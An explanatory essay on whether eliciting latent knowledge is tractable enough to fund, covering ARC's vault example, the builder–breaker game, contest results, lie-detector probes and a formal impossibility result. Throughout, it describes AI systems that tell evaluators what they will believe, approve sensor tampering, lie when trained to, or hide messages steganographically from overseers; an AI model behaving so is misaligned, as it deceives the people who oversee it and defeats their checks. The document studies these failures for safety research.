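# Is eliciting latent knowledge too hard to be worth funding? The tractability objections examined

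## What is latent knowledge, and what does it mean to call the work intractable?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including when the people asking cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not reveal in its outputs. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

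"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They give the example of Neptune. Before September 1846, astronomers could only infer the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus; then Johann Galle saw it through a good telescope. An AI system can be in Galle's position because it has sensors that its users lack. It can also have the same data as its users but interpret them better. For example, a drone might stream its laser range measurements to an operator who sees only a meaningless cloud of points, while the drone's software calculates the distance to a wall from the same points.

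Many researchers accept that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) matters but advise against working on it because they think such work achieves very little. Judging that advice requires knowing what the problem is, which version of it the critics have in mind, and what they mean by "achieves very little".

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a story about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a human to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the vault executes one whose predicted footage looks good to human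 raters.

The raters judge footage, which can mislead them. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a fake behind, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, the thief tapes a photo over the lens. The raters approve because they see a diamond, and training then pushes the AI towards plans of that sort. This can happen even if nobody designed the AI to deceive, because the raters reward any plan that makes the diamond look safe.

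Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is a sensible fix, but they don't want to depend on it. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors together, and they don't want the owners to be in an arms race with their own security system. They would rather ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone is going to cover the lens, then its computation must somewhere take the covered lens into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and the owners only need to get the information out.

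The developers add a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it, usually by gradient descent, adjusting the network's internal numbers step by step to lower a penalty (the loss) for wrong answers. But they can only penalise answers they know are wrong, so they train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that any human can spot it. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

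The questions stay simple. Replying to a reader in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the report, Cotra considered a robber whose technology no human could understand even with an explanation. The reporter only has to answer that the diamond is gone, which anyone can understand, without explaining the technology.

### Two reporters with the same score

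A reporter can do well in training in at least two ways. It can be a direct translator, which answers from the model's own picture of the world, or a human simulator, which answers with what a human evaluator would believe.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator goes through the predictor's variables, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, works out what a human would conclude from them, and reports that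 conclusion.

Training cannot separate the two. Let *h(x, q)* be the answer a human would give to question *q* after seeing the footage and actions *x*, and let *t(x, q)* be the answer that follows from the predictor's internal model of events. The developers chose training cases in which humans are confident and right, so *h(x, q) = t(x, q)* on every one of them, provided the predictor also has the facts right. The loss counts disagreements between the reporter's answers and the human labels, which are *h*, so a reporter that computes either *h* or *t* gets a loss of zero. The two functions differ only on cases outside the training set.

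For the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the pattern looks like this:

| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a thief covers the lens with a crooked photo | An obvious photo | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and leaves a flawless image | The diamond | No | Yes |

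The owners built the reporter for the case in the last row. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because when a human mislabels a training case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

The same difficulty arises in more realistic settings. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is accurate, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. Nobody can tell which it learned until it is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer cannot tell from that case either.

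This doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator instead, since the predictor has already modeled the scene and translating the result may be the most natural way to answer. But they objected that the training method itself gives no assurance of this.

ELK also aims for honesty, which differs from truth. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the one the system assigns the highest probability. A weather model with readings of temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine can give an honest best guess about whether the sun shone and still be wrong. Even a perfect solution to ELK would therefore reproduce the predictor's errors.

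### Three different targets

When people argue about whether ELK is hopeless, they are often arguing about different goals.

ARC's target in 2021 was a worst-case solution, a method that works however the model represents the world. If a predictor could conceivably reason with a Bayes net, the method must succeed on a predictor that does, however unlikely that predictor is. The method must also handle ontology mismatch, where the model's internal concepts do not line up with human ones, as when a model keeps track of atoms and has no single variable for a diamond. The resulting honest system should need about as much compute to train and run as the original, and do the original job about as well. ARC checks proposals on paper with the builder–breaker method, a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any plausible case where it fails. ARC set this strict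 standard because it feared that methods that work on human-level systems would stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent others.

A practical method for the models that companies build is a different target. It can rely on assumptions about real networks that nobody can guarantee, such as that they store "the diamond" in a form close to the human concept. Christiano and colleagues observe that many people who are optimistic about AI safety are tacitly counting on something like this, expecting either that plain training on easy questions will generalise or that researchers will learn to read the relevant facts from the network's internals. A strategy that loses the first round of ARC's game can still be useful for this purpose.

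To test methods for eliciting hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know, so they usually train their own. A model deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret is called a model organism. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes language models trained to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers tried to extract the word with two kinds of methods. Black-box methods use only a model's text. The researchers asked for the word directly, started the model's reply with "My secret word is" and let it finish the sentence, or gave the hints to another model and had it guess. White-box methods also use the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it produces each word.

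White-box access does not guarantee success. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) recovered secrets from a model's internal states even when the model had not stated them. But when an experimenter asked directly for the secret, the model could refuse without recalling it, and the activations then often contained nothing to read. Methods that read internals therefore depend on examining the model while it is using the knowledge.

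The remaining target is a detector of lies told by today's models. Most work on such detectors starts from the belief-relative lie, a statement that a model makes while believing it false, whatever its intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on the narrower category of strategic deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief in pursuit of a goal. The paper contrasts this with a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The owner wrongly believes the dog needs to urinate, but the dog may have no beliefs about what the owner thinks.

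Many lie detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and fit a simple rule, often a weighted sum, that separates them. The rule may pick up something that merely accompanied lying in the examples. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that many strongly tracked other things, such as whether the model was following its instructions.

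Researchers often score lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites 0.76 for an earlier detector that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions, so that detector ranks the lie above the honest answer about three times in four. This makes it useful, but well short of reliable enough to trust on a single answer.

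How well a detector must work depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, separate a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several by picking up general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They judged the strong hope well out of reach. Detectors that did fairly well on models instructed to lie did much worse on model organisms trained to lie, and some performed at roughly chance level.

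Even a perfect lie detector is not a reporter, because there may be no internal sign of a lie if the part of a system that answers questions works as a human simulator and never uses the part that tracks the theft. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond partly to avoid asking whether the AI "is lying". Similarly, Cooney and colleagues say it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals and isn't aware enough of them to report them, however honest it is. A lie detector could still be worth having for ordinary chatbots, even if it contributed little to solving the vault problem.

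### What tractability measures

In everyday speech an intractable problem is one that nobody can solve. People who decide where to put money and careers use the word for a quantity. Tractability is how much progress an extra unit of money or labour buys on a problem. The version most familiar in this field comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where it goes by the name of solvability: if the direct effort on a problem doubled, what fraction of the remaining problem would one expect to solve? The careers organisation multiplies it by two other factors:

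good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The factor on the left is scale, or importance, the middle one is tractability, and the last is neglectedness. Neglectedness is high when few people already work on the problem, because one more dollar is then a larger share of the total. The three factors vary separately. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health and which only a handful of institutes try to prevent at its source. It scores very high on scale and neglectedness, but many scientists stay away because they believe it is too hard. Under the framework, that is a major reason against working on it now, though the other two factors could outweigh it. Critics of funding ELK argue in the same way. They accept that the problem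 is important, and often that it is neglected, but object that it is intractable.

On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem scores 6 if doubling the effort spent on it would solve 10% of it, and 2 if doubling the effort would solve 0.1%. Every two points represent a tenfold difference. Two people who both call ELK "very hard" might give it these two scores, and they would then disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much the next dollar would achieve.

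The framework also uses expected values, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. To show that ELK research is intractable in this sense, an argument has to show that the chance of success is tiny or that extra effort would hardly change it, not just that the research will probably fail. In the 2021 report, Christiano's odds were about 50% that a worst-case solution exists and 25% that the following year would bring major progress. In 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and still called the work an exceptional opportunity. These are one person's judgements, and the later one appeared in a post meant to recruit staff. The 2021 and 2026 estimates also concern different projects, because ARC has largely moved on from training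 reporters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a staff member, describes its current plan, which is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing its internal workings, without waiting for examples.

The score also depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. With ELK this happens even without a motive, because the three targets share a name. Someone thinking of the worst-case solution and someone thinking of a lie detector can give very different estimates of tractability and both be right.

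### Four objections and what they hit

The objection that no proposal survives applies only to the search for a worst-case solution. A single plausible counterexample defeats a method under that standard, and researchers have found one for every method so far. A practical method may work in every real model even if it would fail in some imaginable one.

The ground-truth objection is that nobody has labels known to be correct for what a model believes, so nobody can properly score a method meant to reveal those beliefs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field currently lacks the examples it would need to do so. The objection applies fully to lie detectors, since a lie is by definition a mismatch between statement and belief. It applies partly to practical methods, because an experimenter can check whether the diamond is in a test vault, but that doesn't establish whether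 the model *knew*. It mostly doesn't apply to worst-case theory, because whoever writes a thought experiment stipulates what the model knows.

The third objection is that researchers get weak feedback on whether a method works, so they learn slowly or learn the wrong thing. Christiano and colleagues report hearing this about alignment theory from many machine-learning researchers. They share some of the worry but think their game on paper gives enough feedback. The objection also applies to practical methods, because the failures that matter most would come from models more capable than any available for testing. Lie-detection researchers can get a score within days, but a good score may be little evidence that a method would work on those more capable models.

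Finally, critics say that the results are hard to publish, which makes the field a poor choice for anyone who needs papers to get a job. This career and institutional obstacle would slow progress even if the science were easy. It affects worst-case work the most, because a typical result there is an argument that some proposal fails, with no theorem or benchmark table. Lie detection is the least affected, since it produces the kinds of datasets, scores and comparisons that machine-learning conferences regularly publish.

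## Does the worst-case standard make the problem unsolvable by design?

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a public contest in early 2022, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its researchers wrote that for every training strategy they had thought of, they could describe a case where the trained model gives plainly bad answers to simple questions despite having the knowledge to answer better. A sceptic might conclude that the problem is too hard for anyone. Another possibility is that ARC's rules make winning impossible, which a reader can check by looking at them.

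### The rules of a round

Christiano and colleagues divide a round of the builder–breaker game into five steps. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker answers with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The breaker has to specify how the predictor works internally and how the human labelers reach their answers, but can leave out details irrelevant to the strategy, such as who is president. The builder then describes the reporter they hope training would produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. Finally, the builder can attack the test case, either by asking for more detail until two details contradict each other or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all. The breaker has to find another case if the attack works, and otherwise the builder has to find another strategy.

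The breaker wins only with a wrong answer that meets three conditions. The model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The answer must be indisputably wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. And the model must know the right answer, which is clearest when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Suppose the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because a convincing fake will be standing on the pedestal. If the reporter then answers that the real diamond is still there, the breaker has met every condition.

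Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on informal tests instead. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track where the diamond really is, and the model should predict better because of it. They also set borderline cases aside, so the breaker gains nothing from an example where it is debatable whether the model really made a mistake. This makes the game easier for builders than the words "worst case" suggest.

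The worst-case standard counts any coherent, physically possible case, however unlikely. Nobody at ARC believes that a real predictor is one large Bayes net, yet ARC still rejects a strategy that fails on one. When a reader objected that people don't reason with Bayes nets either, ARC's researchers replied that a builder can't dismiss a case as unrealistic but can exploit any human ability that the simple picture leaves out. Christiano and colleagues add that an honest reporter clearly exists in the Bayes-net world, so it would be odd for a sound method to fail there. They expect a messier network to be harder, if anything, but they argue for this from intuition and cite no experiment.

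### Three attempts to get better data

In the first round, the builder trains the reporter on easy cases and hopes it will generalise, and the breaker offers the human simulator as a counterexample. In each of the next three strategies, the builder tries to obtain labels that a human simulator would get wrong.

One idea is to give the controls to a trusted person, who tries to fool other people watching the camera and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer happens to check three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer answers wrongly and is penalized in training.

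The breaker responds with a reporter that copies a tireless observer who checks all hundred flaws. Its answers differ from the operator's labels only where the predictor misses the trick, and the direct translator would be wrong there too. But the reporter still reasons with human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

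The builder can try to help humans understand more. AI assistants would run experiments, weigh arguments and teach the operator, who could then stage subtler attacks. Researchers have proposed ways to keep such assistants honest, including debate and amplification. In debate, AIs argue before a human judge. Amplification breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as hoped.

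The breaker replies that gradient descent and human science are different ways of acquiring knowledge, and either one might be more efficient for any given fact. A system that predicts how proteins fold, as AlphaFold does, may need far less compute than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The compute budget, which ARC keeps close to that of the original AI, could therefore run out while the predictor still contains knowledge that the assistants haven't managed to teach anyone.

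Imitative generalisation is a more speculative proposal that would use the optimiser to improve human understanding directly. It searches over possible changes to a person's picture of the world, learns how the person would make predictions after adopting each one, and keeps the change that gives the best predictions. With luck, people would then understand the world as well as the predictor models it, using about the same compute. But the search selects only for accurate predictions, and the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well without knowing whether the diamond was in the room.

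All the counterexamples on ARC's contest list build on ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a network uses and the ones people use. A model that tracks atoms is a simple example, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where a person wouldn't recognise what the network computes as a concept.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem unsolvable. They imagine aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering that code unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to everyday objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But they couldn't describe how people would recognise the right match for whatever code the aliens supplied.

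### Penalising the wrong reporter

ARC concluded that better data would not be enough by itself. The remaining hope was to make training prefer the direct translator even though both reporters answer every training question correctly. For that the builder adds a regulariser, a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises

loss on the questions + *λ* × *R*(reporter),

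where *R* is the penalty and *λ* sets its weight. Both reporters have zero loss on the questions, so *R* alone decides between them. The builder needs *R*(direct translator) to be smaller than *R*(human simulator) in every possible world. The breaker needs one world where it is larger.

Penalising computation time may not always favour a translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to run a whole human model to answer a single question, while the translator only has to look up the answer in the predictor. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, the lookup may take more computation than simulating a person.

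The builder can fairly reply that the predictor has already done the difficult inference and the translator can reuse it, while a simulator that tries to reason well would have to start from scratch. To win, the breaker must therefore assume that the training questions never force the simulator to do reasoning that takes a lot of computation. Some questions certainly require such reasoning. Reading an encrypted message, for instance, would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but it would stump the translator as well, so it doesn't help to separate the two. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset on which answering honestly takes less computation than simulation, and they left this possibility for further research.

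Another regulariser uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the theft before the resulting footage, so a direct translator can stop once it has read off the theft. A human simulator needs the complete footage, because something late in the recording, such as a fake screen ripping, might reveal the theft. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that produced the values it reads.

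In the breaker's counterexample, a very competent thief rigs the camera to show a diamond for ever and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. At the moment of rigging, the predictor can't yet compute whether the theft will happen, but it can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe. The reporter that uses the least computation stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so, so it answers "yes" before the theft has taken place.

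### Why ARC wanted a method that cannot fail

ARC chose its worst-case standard mainly because it feared that methods would break suddenly, perhaps without clear warning. A year later, Christiano argued against assuming the worst about such breaks. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (2022), a written debate, Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture predicted that techniques tested in the laboratory would break once AI systems were deployed. For example, models might start keeping notes on the internet, and tools that look for knowledge in a network's weights would then miss it. Christiano asked why such a change would arrive at about the same time as a catastrophe. He argued that researchers can study these changes in advance if models often change how they represent information, and that if a change is supposed to happen only once, Alfour should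 be able to say when and why. Alfour answered that he expected such changes to cause catastrophes.

Christiano's position weakens the case for ARC's standard, because the more warning researchers can expect, the less they need a method that works in every conceivable case. He thought that if deceptive alignment turns out to be a problem at all, researchers will more likely than not be able to study it in the laboratory. (Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later.) His estimate still leaves a sizeable chance that they won't be able to study the problem in advance, and a worst-case method would protect against that.

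Christiano and colleagues also cite speed, arguing that a team can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can think about systems more capable than any it could train. The researchers also expect the ambitious goal to narrow the search by ruling out many strategies early. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* similarly argues that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one, and that the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

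*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) compares working to a worst-case standard with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They didn't believe this was usually true, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption works whether or not anyone is listening.

### The forecast and the prize

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have come much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it hard. That forecast is hard to prove wrong, since either kind of progress would count. Elsewhere they said they didn't know whether ontology identification, the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones, made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

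In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to submit proposals. A proposal could earn $5,000 without solving the problem if the breaker had to assume something new about the world to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center required entrants to handle a world where the predictor could be arbitrarily large and its concepts arbitrarily hard to translate, while human reasoning stayed easy to imitate. After a successful theft, the cameras and controls could be connected to a convincing simulation, so that possibly no further action would reveal the theft. But entrants were also allowed to argue that some of these features are impossible or contradict one another.

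The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000. The 32 prizes averaged a little under $8,000, close to the minimum. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports on an early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

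The prize-winning ideas fell into a few families, and ARC had a counterexample to each:

| The builder's idea | The breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | The reporter passes information in code, through its choice of answers |
| Require answers to change smoothly with the predictor's internal state | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change |
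| Restrict how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It may take less information to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient compression may itself involve simulating a human |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes inside the predictor, then check that its other answers fit | The reporter detects the change and simulates a human who has been told the "what if" |
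| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, for which simulation is cheaper than translation |

A reporter that is useful to another AI was by far the most popular idea, appearing in 16 of the 29 winning entries that ARC listed by family. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, in *ELK contest submission* (2022), built a version in which the system has to make its predictions from the reporter's output. The predictions would suffer with a human simulator because it would throw away much of what the model knows, more than a direct translator would.

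The breaker can reply with steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A reporter could pass on information through its choice of words while the plain meaning of its answers stayed false. The builder can prevent this by allowing only very short answers. The reporter might then send its message by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, so the builder also requires all the answers to be consistent. To counter this, the breaker has to assume that the reporter can efficiently encode a message in its choice among many consistent stories. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to entries that forced the breaker to make it. Entries that could be defeated by simple tricks with wording got honourable mentions.

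The judges acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One entrant objected that the judges had put a proposal in the wrong family and that their counterexample didn't apply to it. ARC accepted that it might have misunderstood the idea and sketched a different counterexample, which it had not yet worked out formally.

The contest offers funders a small test of what extra labour can achieve. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and its researchers were surprised by how much the proposals converged. One participant, who was ineligible for the money, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000, but was not excited about any of them as progress on alignment. Capable newcomers could therefore reach the frontier within days, but they mostly rediscovered known ideas. ARC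 did gain some new tricks and counterexamples, and one of its main aims had been to teach people the problem.

After the contest, an ARC researcher said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found nothing like a core obstruction. The researcher put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three, lower than the estimate of about 50% that Christiano gave in the original report. A later reviewer of that report still described ELK as an open problem.

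### No marks for nearly working

Suppose one strategy would fail in half of all realistic networks and another in one in a million. Under ARC's rules both lose, and the game gives no reason to prefer either. A company choosing between them would base its decision almost entirely on how often each one fails.

A reader of an early draft of the report raised a version of this objection. Christiano and colleagues had suggested combining several regularisers in practice, but the reader saw no argument that each would help in cases where the others failed. If translation is harder than simulation, a penalty on complexity makes things worse. Christiano conceded that the method is poorly equipped to answer most such questions. He said that reasoning without the worst-case standard has to be much messier and draw on experiments, though theoretical work could still supply algorithms to try and difficulties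 to watch for. Those would help an engineer, but a funder couldn't use them to judge how much safer any of the methods would make a system.

The contest in effect graded entries by paying more for those that were harder to break. But the number of extra assumptions needed to break an entry is a poor guide to how probable those assumptions are, and a company would need to know that probability.

Shlegeris explains when the rarity of a failure matters. A misaligned AI will look for any gap in its overseers' defences, so closing most of the gaps achieves very little. Gradient descent does not look for gaps, so if dangerous models exist but training seldom produces one, the risk depends on how often it does. Shlegeris admits to having confused these situations until days before writing the post. One reviewer of the post saw a list with no clear thread, while another was grateful to have discovered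 a confusion of their own.

Both situations occur in the vault. Gradient descent selects the reporter and does not favor bad ones, so a training method that produced a direct translator nine times out of ten would be well worth having. The search for plans, however, goes through many action sequences to find one with good footage and reassuring answers, so it tends to find thefts that the reporter fails to mention. A reporter that is honest about 99% of plans may offer little protection, because the search can settle on one from the remaining 1%. Worst-case thinking therefore suits the choice of plan much better than the choice of reporter, yet ARC lets its breaker pick the reporter too.

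ARC can defend the worst-case standard with the cryptographer's argument that a solution to the pessimistic version of a problem also solves easier versions. Shlegeris accepts this argument as long as nobody has shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

Christiano also pointed out an easy way to use imperfect methods in reply to the same reader. Developers could train many reporters by different methods and investigate whenever any of them reports tampering. If false alarms are manageable, a single direct translator among the reporters would be very useful. Under the game's rules, this counts only if the builder can guarantee that at least one reporter is honest.

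One commenter thought the standard ruled out the most promising solutions. Training data always leave many models possible, so a solution has to rely on some known structure in the network, and the commenter argued that a method can't do this if it must work for every structure. ARC said it would probably not relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why the problem was impossible. Its regularisers are a partial answer, since they are meant to exploit structure that a very wide range of predictors should share, such as working out that a theft happened before predicting the footage. So far the breaker has found exceptions to those as well.

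### How much of the difficulty ARC added

The basic difficulty doesn't depend on ARC's standard. An engineer who can't find a subtle bug already faces it, without any exotic physics. The counterexamples to collecting better data assume only that a predictor could know things its overseers can't learn within the budget, and such a predictor is the reason to want a reporter.

The counterexamples to regularisers depend much more on the worst-case standard. They require a predictor whose concepts take far more computation to translate than a human takes to simulate. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with many layers of increasingly fine physics, and they concede that the example is not particularly realistic and that the layers could not continue indefinitely in a finite world. Whether translation or simulation takes more computation in an actual network is an empirical question, but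 ARC's rules let the breaker choose the answer. The failure of a computation-time penalty under these rules is therefore weak evidence about how it would do in a model that a company has built.

None of this makes the game unwinnable by design. A builder could still win by showing that the features of the breaker's world contradict one another, or by finding a dataset on which honest answers take less computation. ARC's researchers and 197 contest entries failed to do either, but they could have failed as easily at a merely difficult problem as at an impossible one, and it would take a proof to show which kind this is.

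## Has anyone proved that it cannot be done?

Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a common kind of training, in which developers look only at a system's answers and reward those they believe are right, cannot guarantee an honest system. The proof makes the argument about the vault mathematically precise, but it rules out less than the title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests. Arguments from logic and cryptography are broader in one respect, because they also apply to methods that look inside the network.

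### The problem as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with an agent in them. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for its rewards. An arrow from another node into a decision node means the agent can see that other node's value when it chooses.

In their weather example, the chance nodes include temperature, rain, wind and sunshine. The decision is the system's answer to a question about the weather, and the utility is the score it gets for that answer. The system sees all of these facts except sunshine, which it has to infer.

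A variable is observable if the developers can see its value and latent if they can't. The training score can depend only on observable variables. If the developers have no record of sunshine, they can only reward the answer they think is right.

Let *Y* be the variable in question, *D* the system's answer and *x* everything the system observes. The true diagram gives probabilities *P*, and the system's picture of the world gives probabilities *B*, which are its beliefs. An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y* and honest if *D* is the system's best guess, the value *y* that makes *B*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) largest.

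A system can be honest but wrong because it lacks information, as with the weather system, or because its picture of the world is mistaken. Suppose a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. The call is honest but false, even though the referee had the information needed to get it right.

The diagram also needs an evaluator, who forms a best guess *E* about *Y* and gives the system a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess. It is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person, but the evaluator could also be a panel or a piece of software.

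### When rewarding truth works

The paper's Theorem 4.1 is encouraging for developers. It shows that in suitable environments, a capable enough system with the necessary information will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward a system loses by not acting in the best possible way. They build on an earlier result by two members of the team, Richens and Everitt: a system with low regret across many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Its beliefs then differ from the true probabilities by at most a constant *C* times its regret *δ*. If *x* settles the matter, so that the true value *t* has *P*(*Y* = *t* | *x*) = 1, then

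*B*(*Y* = *t* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *Cδ*.

Once *δ* is below 1/(2*C*), the system gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer doesn't change the world it describes. Developers who can check every answer can therefore train for honesty by rewarding truth, but ELK is meant for answers they can't check.

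### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes, meaning that for some *x* in training, the most probable value of *E* differs from the most probable value of *Y*. When an evaluator makes such mistakes, every system that earns the best possible reward is an evaluation simulator and answers dishonestly.

This is because an answer *y* earns *P*(*E* = *y* | *x*) on average. Suppose an engineer misses a certain kind of bug nine times in ten. When a system recognises the bug, calling the code correct earns 0.9 on average and the honest answer earns 0.1. If the engineer instead mislabels 5% of snippets at random, the honest answer still earns the most, 0.95 on average.

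Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. Suppose the evaluator is always right on the training distributions *S* but wrong on some distribution outside *S*. Let *U* reward the best guess about *Y*, and let *Ũ* reward agreement with *E*. Then

best policies under *U* = best policies under *Ũ*, for every distribution in *S*,

while the two differ on at least one distribution outside *S*. A system that pursues *Ũ* everywhere gets full marks in training. If the training method may return any system with full marks, it may return this one.

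The paper's code-checking case illustrates this, here with invented numbers. An engineer correctly labels 1,000 snippets, and two reporters learn from them. One reports what it knows about the code, and the other predicts the engineer's opinion. They then judge 100 new snippets, 40 of which contain bugs that the engineer can't see. Suppose both reporters can find every bug.

| | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
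|---|---|---|
| Training: correct answers | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| New snippets: correct answers | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| New snippets: answers the engineer marks as correct | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The engineer sees only the first and last rows, so would conclude that the simulator is better. Adding the new snippets to the training set with the engineer's labels would make things worse. The honest reporter would then score 1,060 out of 1,100, or about 96%, against 100% for the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1.

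Friedl and colleagues explain why economists' long-established ways of rewarding honest reports don't solve the problem. A scoring rule can pay forecasters so that they do best by stating their real probabilities, and in some auctions the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to the bidder. These methods take a person's goals as given and reward honesty in each case, whereas developers need training to produce a system that stays honest when honesty isn't rewarded. Scoring rules also need the true outcome to calculate the payment.

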